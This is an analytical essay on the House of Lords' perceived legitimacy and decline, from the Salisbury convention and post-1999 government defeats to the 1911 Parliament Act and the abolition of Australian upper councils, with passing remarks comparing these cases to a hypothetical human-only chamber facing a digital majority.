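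Some peers shouted "Not content!" at the bill's first reading. Westminster Brief's *House of Lords (Alternative Second Chamber) Bill [HL]* (2026) records that the presiding peer reminded them of the rule that first readings pass without dissent and declared the bill read. In Mortimer's *The Plaid Cymru Baroness Holding Burnham’s Feet to the Fire* (2026), Smith said she believed the objections came from the Conservative benches.

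The bill would do much less than that reception suggests. According to the text published by UK Parliament, the government would have to start a public consultation within six months of the bill becoming law, run it for at least 12 weeks and publish a response within six months of the consultation ending. Ministers would have to explain how their proposals would represent the nations and regions. The bill does not require elections and defines the new chamber only as one "which is not the House of Lords".

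The Labour MP Simon Opher, who chairs a cross-party group on Lords reform, supports the bill and wants an elected second chamber in the longer term. Opher (2026), in *Reform of the House of Lords is long overdue*, presents the bill as a response to peers talking out the assisted dying bill. He also welcomes the government's announcement of a national commission on electoral reform and suggests that it could consider the second chamber.

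The bill passed its second reading on 23 October. This is weak evidence of support, because peers very rarely defeat a bill at that stage. Two days earlier, Smith had said that if the government meant to act, she would have expected to see a plan by then. Since her bill started in the Lords, the Commons could not use the Parliament Act to pass it over the peers' objections. Even if the Lords agreed to it, it would need time in the Commons.

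In *Plaid Cymru in the Lords*, Evans (2026) reviewed the bill's progress on 25 November and thought it unlikely to become law. By then Labour had carried out only one of its manifesto commitments on the Lords, removing the hereditary peers.

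## How perceived legitimacy governs the Lords' use of their powers

The House of Lords kept the same legal powers after most hereditary peers left in 1999, but the remaining members began to use them more. Before then, peers had usually given way to the Commons, even on bills they could have delayed for a year. One likely reason for the change is perceived legitimacy, meaning how far the public, politicians and peers accept that the house is entitled to use its powers.

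### From Salisbury's doctrine to the Salisbury convention

In 1893 the third Marquess of Salisbury defended the Lords' veto as a way of letting voters decide. By the same argument, a government that had promised a bill in its manifesto and won the election had a strong claim to the peers' consent. In 1945 Labour won a landslide but had just 16 peers, according to the Institute for Government. The Conservative leader in the Lords was Salisbury's grandson, Viscount Cranborne, who later became the fifth marquess. He and Lord Addison, his Labour counterpart, agreed that peers would not vote down bills promised in the governing party's manifesto, since voters had endorsed it.

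This rule, the Salisbury convention, was also prudent. The Commons could already override the Lords under the 1911 Act, and a fight over policies that voters had just backed would have given Labour an excellent reason to cut the peers' powers. (Labour cut them in 1949 anyway.)

Peers held back elsewhere too. They kept an absolute veto over ministers' secondary legislation but used it only once in the 20th century, in 1968, according to *A Stronger Second Chamber?* by the political scientist Meg Russell (2010).

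The convention has no legal force. It applies only to government bills that carry out manifesto promises, as Public Law for Everyone's *Would it be constitutionally improper for the House of Lords to block* explains. Peers can still amend a manifesto bill, and they have more room to do so when the promise is vague. In 2019 the Conservatives promised to make voters show identification at polling stations, but did not say that it had to include a photograph. Rodgers's *Ping Pong* describes how peers used this gap to press, unsuccessfully, for other kinds of identification.

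The Liberal Democrats dispute the whole convention. In 2005 their leader in the Lords called it "the last refuge of legislative scoundrels", and the party argued that it belonged to a time when Conservatives dominated the house. After the 2015 election Lord Wallace, by then the leader of the party's peers, suggested that those peers would not feel bound by it. The party was right that the Conservative majority had been one reason for the convention, but the other reason, that voters choose MPs and not peers, still applied.

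### Russell's account of a strong second chamber

Before 1999 many people expected the removal of hereditary peers to weaken the Lords. Conservatives warned of a "pliant, supplicant body", and an influential theory supported this expectation. The political scientist Arend Lijphart judged second chambers by their formal powers and by how much their membership differed from the first chamber's. He also thought that a chamber without direct elections lacked democratic legitimacy, and so had little real influence whatever its formal powers.

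Matthew Flinders applied this theory to the 1999 reform. The peers were still unelected, and without most of the hereditary members they looked more like the Commons. He lowered Britain's score from 2.5 to 1.75 on Lijphart's scale, where 1 means a single chamber and 4 means two strong ones.

Russell reached the opposite conclusion. According to Hayter's (2013) summary in *The Contemporary House of Lords*, she argues that an effective second chamber needs a membership distinct from the first chamber's, enough formal power to make that chamber think again, and enough legitimacy in the public's eyes to use that power. She treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. Elections are one source of it, but a fair balance between parties, independent members and expertise can also add to it. A chamber could therefore become stronger without gaining legal powers or holding elections.

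Legitimacy matters because peers take a risk when they vote to block a government bill. If the public sides with ministers, the Commons can override the Lords and perhaps cut their powers again. But government MPs may rebel and ministers may back down if the public sides with the peers. In 2008 the Commons approved, by a majority of only nine, a plan to hold terrorist suspects for up to 42 days without charge. After the Lords rejected it, the government dropped the plan instead of risking asking its own MPs to vote on it again.

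### What peers, MPs and the public thought

Russell surveyed peers in 2005 and 2007 and got 396 and 381 replies, more than half the house each time. The respondents matched the membership by party, length of service and type of peerage. In 2007, 76% thought the 1999 reform had made the Lords more legitimate, and 86% thought it had made peers more confident about demanding policy changes.

Peers had obvious reasons to think well of their own house, and nobody had asked them the same questions before the reform. MPs' views are better evidence, since a stronger Lords could make their work harder. In a 2004 survey of 195 MPs, 57% agreed that the Lords had become more legitimate. But among Labour MPs, whose own government had made that case for the reform, 75% agreed, which implies that only about a third of other MPs did.

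The public seemed willing to let the Lords block bills. Voters apparently cared little about the convention against blocking manifesto bills, which peers treated as binding. In a 2005 poll of 1,007 people by the research company MORI, 66% said the Lords were at least sometimes justified in blocking a manifesto bill that had little public support, and 64% said the same of other bills.

Ipsos' *House of Lords Survey* asked 2,044 adults in October 2007 how much each of seven features mattered to the legitimacy of the Lords, and which two mattered most.

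| Feature | Very important | One of the two most important |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy appointments | 69% | 28% |
| Careful, detailed work on bills | 66% | 29% |
| Many expert members | 49% | 19% |
| Decisions in line with public opinion | 48% | 37% |
| Some elected members | 45% | 21% |
| A fair balance between parties | 41% | 21% |
| Many independent members | 36% | 24% |

Elections ranked low on the list, which fits Russell's view that an unelected chamber can have some legitimacy. People also rated how the Lords did its work slightly above how the Commons did, by 49% to 46%, although only 30% approved of how members of the Lords got their seats. But the survey had no question about which house should win when the two disagreed.

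The high score for trustworthy appointments is awkward for governments. A prime minister who keeps losing votes in the Lords can appoint more supporters, but Horne argues that heavy use of this power erodes public trust. He cites Lord Forsyth's complaint that voters notice the house mainly when someone questions an appointment or a member's conduct.

### Defeats and insistences

The usual measure of the Lords' assertiveness is the number of government defeats. Hansard (1995) defines a defeat as a vote in which government whips were the losing side's tellers, the members who count the votes. Most defeats are on amendments, so one bill can produce many, and the Commons can reverse each one. The table combines Russell's figures with later counts from the Institute for Government, Rodgers, and Elgot (2026), in *How rebel peers are obstructing Labour*. The yearly rates after 2007 are approximate.

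| Period | Government | Defeats | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Labour | 343 | 75 |
| 1979–97 | Conservative | 241 | 13 |
| 1997–99, before the reform | Labour | 70 | 27 |
| 1999–2001, after the reform | Labour | 38 | 24 |
| 2001–05 | Labour | 245 | 63 |
| 2005–07 | Labour | 107 | 43 |
| 2010–15 | Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition | 99 | 20 |
| 2019–21 session | Conservative | 114 | 83 |
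| 2021–22 session | Conservative | 129 | 134 |
| 2024–26 session, to January 2026 | Labour | 111 | 75 |

The 2021–22 total is the record for a single session, although Elgot puts it at 128. She counted 111 in the 2024–26 session with at least four months left, but that session was also unusually long.

These numbers are weak evidence that the 1999 reform made the Lords bolder. In the 1975–76 session, when the house still had all its hereditary members, the Labour government lost 126 of 146 votes, almost as many defeats as in the record 2021–22 session.

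Peers' response when the Commons rejected their amendments changed much more. Peers can drop a rejected amendment or insist on it, which sends the bill back to the Commons in an exchange MPs and peers call ping-pong. In the three years from October 1974, the Commons rejected over 400 Lords amendments, and the peers gave up almost all of them. Hansard (1991) shows the same habit under Margaret Thatcher. The Lords defeated her government four times each on a health service bill and a social security bill, and when the Commons reversed these defeats, the peers did not insist.

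By Russell's count, the Lords insisted on amendments to only four bills in the 1974–79 Parliament. They did so on 17 bills between 2001 and 2005, and on 11 more in the next two years. One of these disputes, over the detention of terrorist suspects, led to a 32-hour sitting.

The Lords often won concessions when they defeated the government. A study that Russell co-wrote followed 274 defeats between 1999 and 2006. The government accepted all or most of what the Lords wanted in 40% of cases, made very minor concessions in 17% and rejected the rest outright. Ministers also began to plan for resistance. Former ministers from the 1970s told Russell that they had hardly thought about the Lords, but after the 1997 election ministers had to write a strategy for getting each bill through the Lords before they could introduce it. This planning began two years before the hereditary peers left, so the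 reform cannot have been its original cause.

### Party balance as another explanation

The 1999 reform also ended Conservative dominance of the Lords. Active peers in 1975–76 included 292 Conservatives, 149 Labour members and 30 Liberals. By 2008 Labour and the Conservatives had about 200 each, with about 70 Liberal Democrats and 200 Crossbenchers, so no party had a majority. Perhaps governments lost votes simply because they could no longer win without help from another party.

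This explains the defeats well. Of 283 government defeats between 1999 and 2005, only 12 came when the Liberal Democrats sided with the government. If their votes were decisive, defeats should have become rarer once they joined the government, and they did, falling to about 20 a year under the coalition of 2010 to 2015. Defeats then rose sharply under Boris Johnson, whose Conservative government faced both Labour and the Liberal Democrats. Changes in the Lords' legitimacy are unlikely to explain this pattern, because its legitimacy would have had to fall in 2010 and be far higher by 2019.

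The government's own conduct added to the later total of defeats. In January 2022 it lost 14 Lords votes in one day on a police bill, after adding new criminal offences that the Commons had not examined.

Party numbers explain less well why peers stopped backing down. In the 1970s the Conservatives had enough votes to insist on almost anything, but they rarely did. After 1999 no party could insist on its own, yet the house insisted much more often. Tony Blair's huge Commons majorities and disputed terrorism laws may account for some of this. The Lords had also insisted four times on a bill about European elections in 1998, before the hereditary peers left. Even so, the contrast with the 1970s is large, and Russell's view that peers felt more entitled to hold out explains it better than party numbers do.

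The two explanations also overlap. Liberal Democrats said they could challenge the Commons with a clear conscience because the party balance in the Lords was closer to the way people had voted. If they meant it, the new balance gave them the votes to defeat governments and also a reason to feel justified in doing so.

Peers' support for restraint also depended on who was in power. In Russell's 2007 survey, when Labour was in government, 54% of Labour peers agreed that the Lords should not block secondary legislation, compared with only 12% of Conservatives and 5% of Liberal Democrats.

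### Tax credits in 2015

In 2015 a Conservative government tried to cut tax credits, which topped up the incomes of low earners, through secondary legislation. The Salisbury convention covers bills, so it did not apply. In October peers voted down a Liberal Democrat motion to reject the cuts outright, but they voted to delay a decision until ministers had answered critics and offered to protect people who would lose money. The chancellor, George Osborne, dropped the cuts the next month.

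Ministers said that the Lords had broken a centuries-old understanding that the Commons decides on taxes and spending. Their opponents replied that the government could have put the cuts in a money bill, which the Lords can delay for only a month, but had chosen a faster procedure that let the peers veto them. This was a good legal argument, but the understanding had never depended on what the law allowed.

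The Spectator Australia reported that peers felt emboldened because they believed the public was on their side. The Lords as a whole still chose the milder motions, perhaps because an outright veto would have been harder to defend. The dispute came during the unusually combative 2015–16 session, which accounted for five of the 35 votes on secondary legislation that governments had lost since 1950 (UKPOL, 2016).

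The Conservatives had once taken a different view. In 1999 Lord Strathclyde, then their leader in the Lords, declared the convention against defeating secondary legislation "dead". After the tax credits vote, the government asked him to review the Lords' powers, and he recommended replacing their veto over such legislation with a right to ask the Commons to think again. Ministers abandoned the idea in 2016.

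### The Employment Rights Bill in 2025

The dispute over the Employment Rights Bill came closer to breaching the Salisbury convention, because Labour's manifesto had promised workers protection against unfair dismissal from their first day in a job. Peers wanted a six-month qualifying period. They repeatedly sent the bill back to the Commons, and the government gave way.

In *Can Starmer stop the Tory dinosaurs blocking the House of Lords?*, Croft (2026) writes that ministers had to either give up a large part of the package or keep it intact and use the Parliament Act, which would have delayed the bill by more than a year.

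The argument continued after the concession because ministers also decided to abolish the limit on compensation for unfair dismissal, which was then the lower of a year's pay and £118,223. On 10 December peers voted by 244 to 220 for a review of the limit. Nation.Cymru's *UK Government blame hereditary peers for workers' rights vote loss in Lords* (2025) reports that 202 of the 244 were Conservatives, including 34 hereditary peers. Without those 34, the government would have won by ten votes. The business minister, Chris Bryant, emphasised this in the Commons the next day. The bill became law later that month.

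Whether the peers broke the convention depends on how strictly one reads it. They never voted the bill down, but in 2006 a committee of both houses concluded that the convention also ruled out "wrecking amendments" that change what a manifesto bill is meant to do. A six-month wait is hard to reconcile with a promise of protection from the first day.

In *Holding the government to account in the Lords*, Lord True, the Conservative leader there, defends the outcome as a sensible compromise that spared employers a serious risk when hiring. He adds that Labour won more than half of its whipped votes that session, whereas the Conservatives had won fewer than a third in their last session in office. This comparison fairly answers complaints that the Lords treated Labour uniquely badly. But True's own side repeatedly sent the employment bill back, even though he had opened the session by hoping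 for an end to repetitive ping-pong, as he recalled in Parallel Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026).

Perceived legitimacy does not explain this episode very well. The government was about to expel the hereditary peers, and Labour sources told Croft that anger about this was the main reason for Conservative obstruction. An adviser told Elgot about hearing two Conservative peers agree to undermine all the government's bills. These are one side's accounts, but members who expect to lose their seats do have less reason to protect the reputation of the house, so a threat to remove them can weaken their restraint.

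### Why removing members can strengthen the Lords

When a government removes the members of a chamber who are hardest to defend, it also loses its best argument for ignoring the rest. Labour took away hundreds of Conservative votes by removing most hereditary peers, but it was then harder to dismiss the remaining members as people who had inherited their seats. Jack Straw, then Labour's leader of the Commons, told the 2006 committee that the more governments modernised the membership of the Lords, the more the house wanted to assert its powers.

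Something similar may happen after the removal of the last hereditary peers in April 2026. Bryant could blame them for the defeat of December 2025, but ministers can no longer blame them for new defeats. On 20 July 2026 the government lost a vote on a housing bill by 232 to 146, and UK Parliament's *Social Housing Bill [HL]* (2026) lists 147 Conservatives in the majority, one more than the government's total vote. One of them was Lord Altrincham, who had voted against the government on a schools bill in April as a hereditary peer and had since become a life peer.

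One vote cannot establish a trend, and peers still observe some limits. In December 2026 they gave a second reading to a government bill on the legacy of the Northern Ireland conflict, although Conservatives thought it did too little to protect army veterans (The Irish Times, *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment*, 2026).

If humans elected the members of a human-only chamber, it could start with more legitimacy than the Lords ever had, at least among humans. Its members would probably then use their powers more freely than peers have. But the Lords got their way on 42-day detention because the government's own MPs were wavering, and support from humans alone would not make a digital majority any more willing to give way.

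## Whether lack of legitimacy caused the Lords' decline

The unelected House of Lords lost its veto, half of its delaying power and finally its hereditary members. Its lack of elections is one possible cause. Scholars have also pointed to the peers' bias towards one party, the declining wealth of landowners, the ease of changing the British constitution, and the Irish members who held the balance of power in the Commons in 1910. The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt offers a reason why conservative elites accepted losses like these. Each explanation leads to a different prediction.

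| Explanation | When the Lords should have lost ground | What they should have lost |
|---|---|---|
| A wider franchise made inherited power indefensible | Soon after each big extension of the vote, under either party | Inherited seats first |
| The Lords blocked only one party's bills | When that party controlled the Commons | Whatever stood in its way |
| Landowners were losing wealth and influence | Gradually, from the farming slump of the 1870s | Influence first, legal powers later |
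| An ordinary law could change the constitution | Whenever a government wished | Anything the government chose |
| Irish members held the balance | In 1910 or soon after | The power to stop Home Rule |
| Conservatives could win elections without the Lords | Once the party was well organised | Powers it no longer needed, without a fight to the end |

### The wider franchise

The growth of the electorate does not closely match the timing of the Lords' decline. The Act of 1884 increased the electorate to more than 5.7 million, yet the peers rejected Home Rule in 1893 and their side won the next election. They lost the veto in 1911, when most adults still had no vote. Close (1977), in *The Collapse of Resistance to Democracy*, calls it a myth that nearly all men could vote before 1914. Parliament extended the vote to most adults in 1918 and completed universal suffrage in 1928, but no government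 cut the Lords' powers again until 1949.

The form of the Lords' decline also counts against lack of legitimacy as the cause. People who objected to inherited power should have objected first to inherited seats, but most hereditary members kept theirs for 88 years after the Lords lost its veto. Removing them has not produced an elected house either. The government announced another list of life peers on 16 July 2026 (Prime Minister's Office, *Political Peerages July 2026*, 2026).

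The election of January 1910 also fits poorly with the view that lack of legitimacy caused the Lords' decline. Lloyd George had asked a crowd in Newcastle whether 500 men "chosen accidentally from among the unemployed" should override the judgment of millions. If voters had shared his indignation, the Liberals should have gained seats. McLean's *The 1909 budget and the destruction of the unwritten constitution* gives them 400 seats in 1906. They fell to 275 in January 1910, while the Unionists rose from 157 to 273.

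Some of that fall was a return to normal after an exceptional landslide. The Liberals had also lost eight by-elections in 1908, according to Bercow. McLean and Nou, in *Why should we be beggars with the ballot in our hand?*, think the trend pointed to a Unionist victory if the Lords had not forced an election by rejecting the budget. The quarrel with the peers may therefore have saved the government, but it only limited the Liberals' losses and did not amount to a popular revolt against the hereditary principle.

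The wider franchise probably mattered more through its effect on policy than through its effect on the Lords' legitimacy. McLean and Nou argue that the Act of 1884 moved the median voter down the income scale, which helps to explain the first old age pensions and the taxes that paid for them. The median peer was still a landowner, so the two houses would have come to disagree over taxes and spending even if nobody had questioned the peers' right to sit.

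### One party's grievance

The peers' bias explains which governments acted much better than their lack of legitimacy does. A Liberal government took away the veto, and Labour governments passed the Acts of 1949, 1999 and 2026. Conservative governments passed the Acts of 1958 and 1963, which took no powers or seats from hereditary members. According to Reviews in History's *House of Lords Reform Since 1911*, the political scientists Peter Dorey and Alexandra Kelso see the 1958 Act as a clever way to defuse Labour's criticism of heredity before it led to something worse.

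In *The role and power of the Victorian House of Lords*, Salmon (2025) thinks the peers would surely have defeated Catholic emancipation in 1829 if a Liberal ministry had proposed it. Asquith later made a similar point to George V, writing that under a Conservative majority in the Commons the two houses always agreed and the Parliament Act was "a dead letter".

But the bias was at least eighty years old by 1911, and Liberals had governed for most of the period between 1846 and 1886 without curbing the Lords. They could tolerate the bias because the peers usually delayed Liberal measures and then gave way. In 1868, for example, the Lords rejected Gladstone's first moves to disestablish the Anglican Church in Ireland, but they passed a compromise after he won that year's election.

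After 1906 the peers were less accommodating. Bercow thinks they could have offered constructive amendments to the Education Bill instead of wrecking it. Murray (2009) describes Lloyd George's budget as a way around the veto, not a trap for the peers. When they rejected the budget too, a Liberal government could no longer work with the house as it stood.

Party interest also explains why the Liberals left the membership alone. *The Liberal Party and the Constitution* (Bogdanor, 2007) argues that both Asquith and Attlee knew a more legitimate house would be a greater threat to a government of the left. Richard Crossman, the minister behind Labour's failed bill of 1969, said his party would rather keep "an indefensible anachronism" than have a second chamber with real power. If Bogdanor is right, the hereditary peers kept their seats for so long partly because they had little legitimacy.

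Self-interest explains the reform of 1999 less well. Labour removed hundreds of Conservative peers, which was certainly in its interest, but it left the Lords' powers alone and ended up with a house more willing to stand up to it. A party that cared only about passing its bills would have again shortened the time the Lords could delay them. Dorey and Kelso find that, throughout the century, almost the only thing Labour agreed on about the Lords was that hereditary peers had no place in the legislature. Principle therefore probably counted for more in 1999 and 2026 than in 1911.

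### The Irish votes

After the election of January 1910, the Liberals had 275 of the 670 seats. Labour's 40 seats still left them 21 short of a majority, but the 82 Irish Nationalists could give them one even without Labour, so Asquith had to satisfy the Irish.

The Irish demand for Home Rule ruled out a gentler reform Asquith had once preferred. In 1907 a cabinet committee under Lord Ripon had proposed settling disputes through a joint conference of the two houses. Bogdanor calls Asquith the moving spirit behind this plan. Campbell-Bannerman overruled the committee and insisted instead on a power of delay, which the philosopher James Mill had suggested in 1836. By 1910 Asquith was prime minister, but neither the Irish nor Labour would have accepted the Ripon plan.

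Bogdanor concludes that the Lords' present powers owe more to the Irish party than to any reasoned view of what a second chamber is for. Norton (2012) goes further in *Resisting the Inevitable?*, arguing that the Parliament Act resulted from the parties' positions on Home Rule, not from a clash between peers and people or a debate of principle. He thinks those positions also explain why the Lords' powers were changed and not their composition.

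This argument is convincing about the final shape of the Act, but less so about its origin. The Commons had voted to limit the veto in June 1907, when the Liberals had a majority without Irish votes. Irish votes in 1910 made it very hard for Asquith to delay the reform or weaken it. They do not explain the later Acts, since no Irish party held the balance of power in 1949, 1999 or 2026.

### A constitution that a statute could change

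Britain has no special procedure for constitutional amendments, so a government can change the Lords with an ordinary Act. But until 1911 such an Act needed the peers' consent, which the Liberals got that year only by threatening to create new peers. The ease of amendment therefore explains little about why the Lords lost power in 1911.

The Commons' power to change the Lords by itself explains a good deal about what came afterwards. Labour relied on that power in 1949, and the prospect of its use weakened the peers' bargaining position in 1999 and 2026. But the power does not determine when a government uses it or for what purpose.

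The Conservatives could have used the same freedom to restore the veto. They led or shared in most governments between 1915 and 1945, and they had the most to gain from a strong House of Lords. Yet Close finds that even they let it become unimportant. In the summer of 1927, a Conservative government proposed to strengthen the house, but 87 of its own backbenchers signed amendments against the plans, while 101 signed one in support.

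Only six of those 87 opponents had entered Parliament before 1918, compared with 19 of the 101 supporters. Most MPs on both sides had entered later, so the split was not strictly generational, but the difference suggests that Conservatives who had only ever faced a mass electorate were less keen to defend the Lords. Party interest alone cannot explain their reluctance, because a stronger house would have helped their party.

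### Cannadine and the landed fortunes

The historian David Cannadine sees the loss of the veto as one episode in the aristocracy's much longer decline. According to the London Review of Books, his *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* follows the wealth, power and status of the landed class from its peak around 1870, when it consisted of about seven thousand men and their families. Imports of grain and meat from the Americas cut the income from their estates, taxes on income and inheritance rose, and elected county councils took over their role in local government. First Things' *Aristocrats at Bay* adds that Cannadine thinks the peers of 1911 had no choice, and so rejects the charge that they were weak-willed.

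The political side of this argument is well supported. According to Bercow's figures, landowners fell between 1868 and 1910 from almost half of Conservative MPs to little more than a quarter, and from 26% of Liberal MPs to 7%. A House of Commons with so few landowners was much more willing to tax land and quarrel with the peers.

The economic side of the argument is weaker. A reviewer in the London Review of Books praises the book but complains that it has thousands of figures about individuals and almost no statistics about the class as a whole. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) supplies some from all the available probate records of peers, which value what people leave at death. Peers' average wealth did not fall during the farming depression of the late 19th century, in absolute or relative terms. The serious decline began with the Second World War, nearly thirty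 years after the Lords lost their veto.

The study's probate data leave out property tied up in family settlements, which included a lot of land. The study argues that this makes the peers look poorer than they were, but the omission could also hide a fall in the value of the settled estates. The result is therefore more reliable for peers' personal fortunes than for their land.

Some of the economic decline may have followed from the political defeat. According to a review in the *London Review of Books*, Lloyd George's threats against landowners frightened many of them into selling. A writer in the *Estates Gazette* estimated in 1925 that about a quarter of England had changed hands since around 1910, although the reviewer wonders how anyone could have known.

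Peers also continued to serve in government after their house was weakened. Salmon counts five in Attlee's first cabinet in 1945 and seven in Churchill's in 1951. The chamber still has wealthy members, too. Macartney (2026), in *From aristocracy to ‘assetocracy’*, examines the fortunes and interests of life peers and how far the removal of the hereditary members changed who holds power.

### Ziblatt's argument about party organisation

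Ziblatt (2017) argues in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* that whether old elites accepted democracy or fought it depended on whether they had a party that could win elections. British Conservatives built up clubs, local activists and a professional organisation before most working men could vote. German conservatives relied on rigged voting rules instead, and resisted even small reforms because they could not expect to win fairly.

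Ziblatt's best example is Salisbury. In Harvard Gazette's *The rocky road to democracy* (2017), Ziblatt says that in the 1860s Salisbury thought votes for the working class would ruin him and his fellow landowners. By the 1880s, Salisbury was working closely with party officials who studied population data to find winnable seats. He never came to like democracy, but he had learned to benefit from it.

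Ziblatt also uses government bond prices, which tend to swing when investors fear upheaval. Harvard Magazine's *Review of Daniel Ziblatt, “Conservative Political Parties”* reports that these prices were unusually unstable around the Reform Act of 1832 but barely moved around the Acts of 1867 and 1884. This fits his account, although investors may have been calmer about the later Acts simply because the first had done them no harm.

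The argument helps explain why the hedgers in the Lords were willing to give up the veto. Their party had just gained 116 seats and could reasonably expect to govern again soon, and it did not need a veto while in office. Losing the veto would therefore harm the party but not ruin it.

But strong organisation had not stopped the same party, the Unionists, from rejecting the budget in 1909 and using the Lords to make up for a lost election. Their behaviour after 1911 is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Once they could no longer veto Home Rule, many of them supported armed resistance to it by Protestants in Ulster, in the north of Ireland. Andrew Bonar Law, who had replaced Balfour as leader, said in July 1912 that he could imagine no resistance there that he would not support.

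In March 1914 about 60 cavalry officers said they would resign rather than move against Ulster, and the next month gunrunners landed 30,000 rifles at Larne. McLean believes that the outbreak of the First World War may have been all that prevented a civil war. Harvard Magazine instead credits the Conservatives with restraint, because they shut out their extremists and compromised once the war had begun. McLean's view is more convincing, since the party had shown little restraint before the war changed its priorities. Ziblatt's theory explains why the peers gave up the veto in 1911, but not why their party then came so close to defying Parliament.

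### Motive, justification and limit

A lack of legitimacy can motivate politicians to act against people they believe hold power wrongly. This motive looks weak in 1911. Liberals who cared mainly about legitimacy would have changed who sat in the Lords, but most Liberals did not want a stronger second chamber. Bogdanor suspects that the Act's preamble promised a "popular" chamber mainly to satisfy the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. Most of the Irish members wanted to leave Westminster altogether, so they had little reason to care who sat in its second chamber.

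The Lords' lack of legitimacy was far more a justification for curbing them than a cause of their decline. Lloyd George attacked the peers as 500 unemployed men after he had framed the budget to get around them. The Unionists also claimed to speak for the people, and dropped the claim when it suited them. Sir William Anson, a leading Unionist constitutional lawyer, wrote in 1914 that no referendum or general election could alter his belief that Ulster's Protestants were right to resist.

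The evidence is strongest that a lack of legitimacy limited how far the Lords could resist. By 1911 even the ditchers did not rest their case on birth alone. *Populist constitutionalism and the Unionist Party during the 1911 House of Lords' crisis* (Sayle, 2021) shows that they had a coherent programme to make aristocratic power legitimate again, and that referendums were central to it. Peers who claimed to be protecting the voters' right to decide were in a difficult position once the voters had twice returned a majority for the government. They had no electorate of their own, and the King would not refuse ministers who had one.

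This limit depended on the issue. When voters seemed to agree with the peers, as they did over Home Rule in the 1895 election, the peers could hold out.

### What the evidence supports

The best-supported account combines several of these causes. The peers' bias gave the Liberals and then Labour a reason to act. Irish votes determined when the Liberals acted and held them to leaving the Lords only a power of delay. The threat of new peers, and later the Parliament Acts, gave governments the means to overcome the Lords' resistance. Lack of legitimacy left the peers with few allies when they resisted, and made later Conservatives reluctant to restore the Lords' lost powers.

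The evidence for party bias as a cause is strong, since every government that took powers or seats from the Lords came from the side whose bills the Lords had blocked. The evidence for the Irish votes is nearly as strong, but only for 1911. Lack of legitimacy probably limited the Lords' resistance, though the evidence is what people argued and declined to do, which can always be interpreted in other ways. As a motive for curbing the Lords, it is doubtful before 1999 and plausible after that. Falling landed wealth seems to have contributed little to the loss of the veto.

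The Lords' bias and lack of legitimacy are impossible to separate completely, because both came from inherited seats. The Liberals could win any number of elections and still face the same hostile majority, whereas an elected second chamber would probably have swung towards them in 1906. Britain has therefore never tested what a government does to a chamber that is both legitimate and permanently opposed to it, as a human-only chamber facing a digital majority could well be.

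## What happened to unelected chambers and reserved seats elsewhere

Britain had partisan peers, inherited seats and a constitution that an ordinary Act could change, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Other countries had similar chambers with different rules for changing them. Queensland and New Zealand abolished their appointed councils by ordinary law. In New South Wales, Canada, the United States and Ireland, abolition also needed the agreement of voters, states or provinces, and those chambers still exist.

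The closest precedent for a human-only chamber comes from Zimbabwe, which reserved 20 seats in its lower house for a small white minority that had recently ruled the country. The rule protecting them expired after seven years, and the government abolished the seats within months.

### Queensland's lost referendum

The British colonies of New South Wales and Queensland each had an elected Legislative Assembly and an appointed Legislative Council. Governors appointed councillors for life and could appoint as many as they liked. In Queensland most councillors were conservative, and they treated the parties much as the Lords did. Queensland Parliament's *Abolition of the Legislative Council* (2022) reports that a Labor premier, while arguing for abolition, claimed the Council had rejected only one bill from the conservative government of 1911 to 1915 but many from the Labor government that followed.

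At first, changing the council's membership required a two-thirds majority in both houses. But an ordinary majority could repeal this rule, and did so in 1908. A second Act that year let the government put a bill to a referendum if the council refused it in two successive sessions. Loveland (2023), in *Assessing the Legitimacy of Referendums as a Vehicle for Constitutional Amendment*, explains that the premier, William Kidston, expected referendums to be rare because he thought councillors would give way rather than lose a vote of the whole electorate.

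Labor won 45 of the 72 assembly seats in 1915 under T. J. Ryan. The council twice rejected his bill to abolish it, and he called a referendum. William Taylor, a councillor, went to court to stop him. He argued, among other things, that the assembly and the voters were only delegates of the full legislature, so they could not abolish part of it. Australia's High Court rejected this argument. British hunters tried much the same one in 2005.

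Ryan won in court but lost the referendum on 5 May 1917, when 179,105 people (61%) voted against abolishing the council and 116,196 voted for it. The wording may have confused some voters, because anyone who wanted to end the council had to vote for a bill with "Legislative Council" in its title. Ryan's biographer suggested that some people ticked the wrong box. This would have changed the result only if more than one in six of those who voted to keep the council did so by mistake, which seems unlikely.

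Labor then tried packing the council. The governor appointed 13 Labor councillors in 1918 and three more in 1919, but Labor still lacked a majority, and he refused to appoint any more. He retired in early 1920 and was temporarily replaced by William Lennon, who had been the Labor speaker of the assembly a few weeks earlier. On 19 February Lennon appointed 14 more Labor members, whom the press called the "suicide squad", giving the party a majority.

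The new premier, Edward Theodore, campaigned on abolition in the 1920 election and argued that a victory would make another referendum unnecessary. On 26 October 1921 the council voted 28 to 10 to abolish itself and met for the last time the next day. Opponents petitioned London to block the bill. Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, considered the bill a local matter and advised the King to approve it, which he did in March 1922. Under the Act, as printed by Queensland Parliament (1922), ministers could let former councillors keep their free rail passes and the use of the parliamentary library, a much smaller concession than the life peerages of 2026.

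The 1917 referendum did not protect the council because the 1908 Act only gave governments an additional way to pass a bill. They could still pass one through both houses, and Labor controlled both after the new appointments. Voters did not punish the party for ignoring their decision, and Labor increased its seats to 43 at the next election, in 1923.

Theodore told the assembly that an upper house was an evil if it obstructed the lower house and unnecessary if it was merely an echo. By then, his own party's appointments had ensured that the council would agree with the assembly.

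### The referendum lock in New South Wales

Labor tried the same method in New South Wales and failed. In 1926 the premier, Jack Lang, persuaded the governor to appoint enough Labor councillors to pass an abolition bill, but some of the party's councillors did not support it. They had seats for life, so Lang could do little about it.

He lost the 1927 election to a conservative coalition under Thomas Bavin, whose government tried to prevent another attempt to abolish the council. Its 1929 law, known as section 7A, required a majority of voters to approve any abolition bill in a referendum before the bill could go to the governor for assent. Any bill to repeal section 7A needed the same approval. Earlier safeguards had lacked this protection, and ordinary parliamentary majorities had removed them in Queensland in 1908 and in New South Wales in 1857.

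Hardly anyone expected section 7A to work. Bavin's attorney general told the council that a later parliament could simply repeal it, and Lang called it "so much waste paper". Labor complained that Bavin was demanding a referendum from his opponents without holding one himself. Bavin replied that voters had already approved the idea by electing his party in 1927. Theodore had used the same reasoning to justify abolishing Queensland's council without a second referendum.

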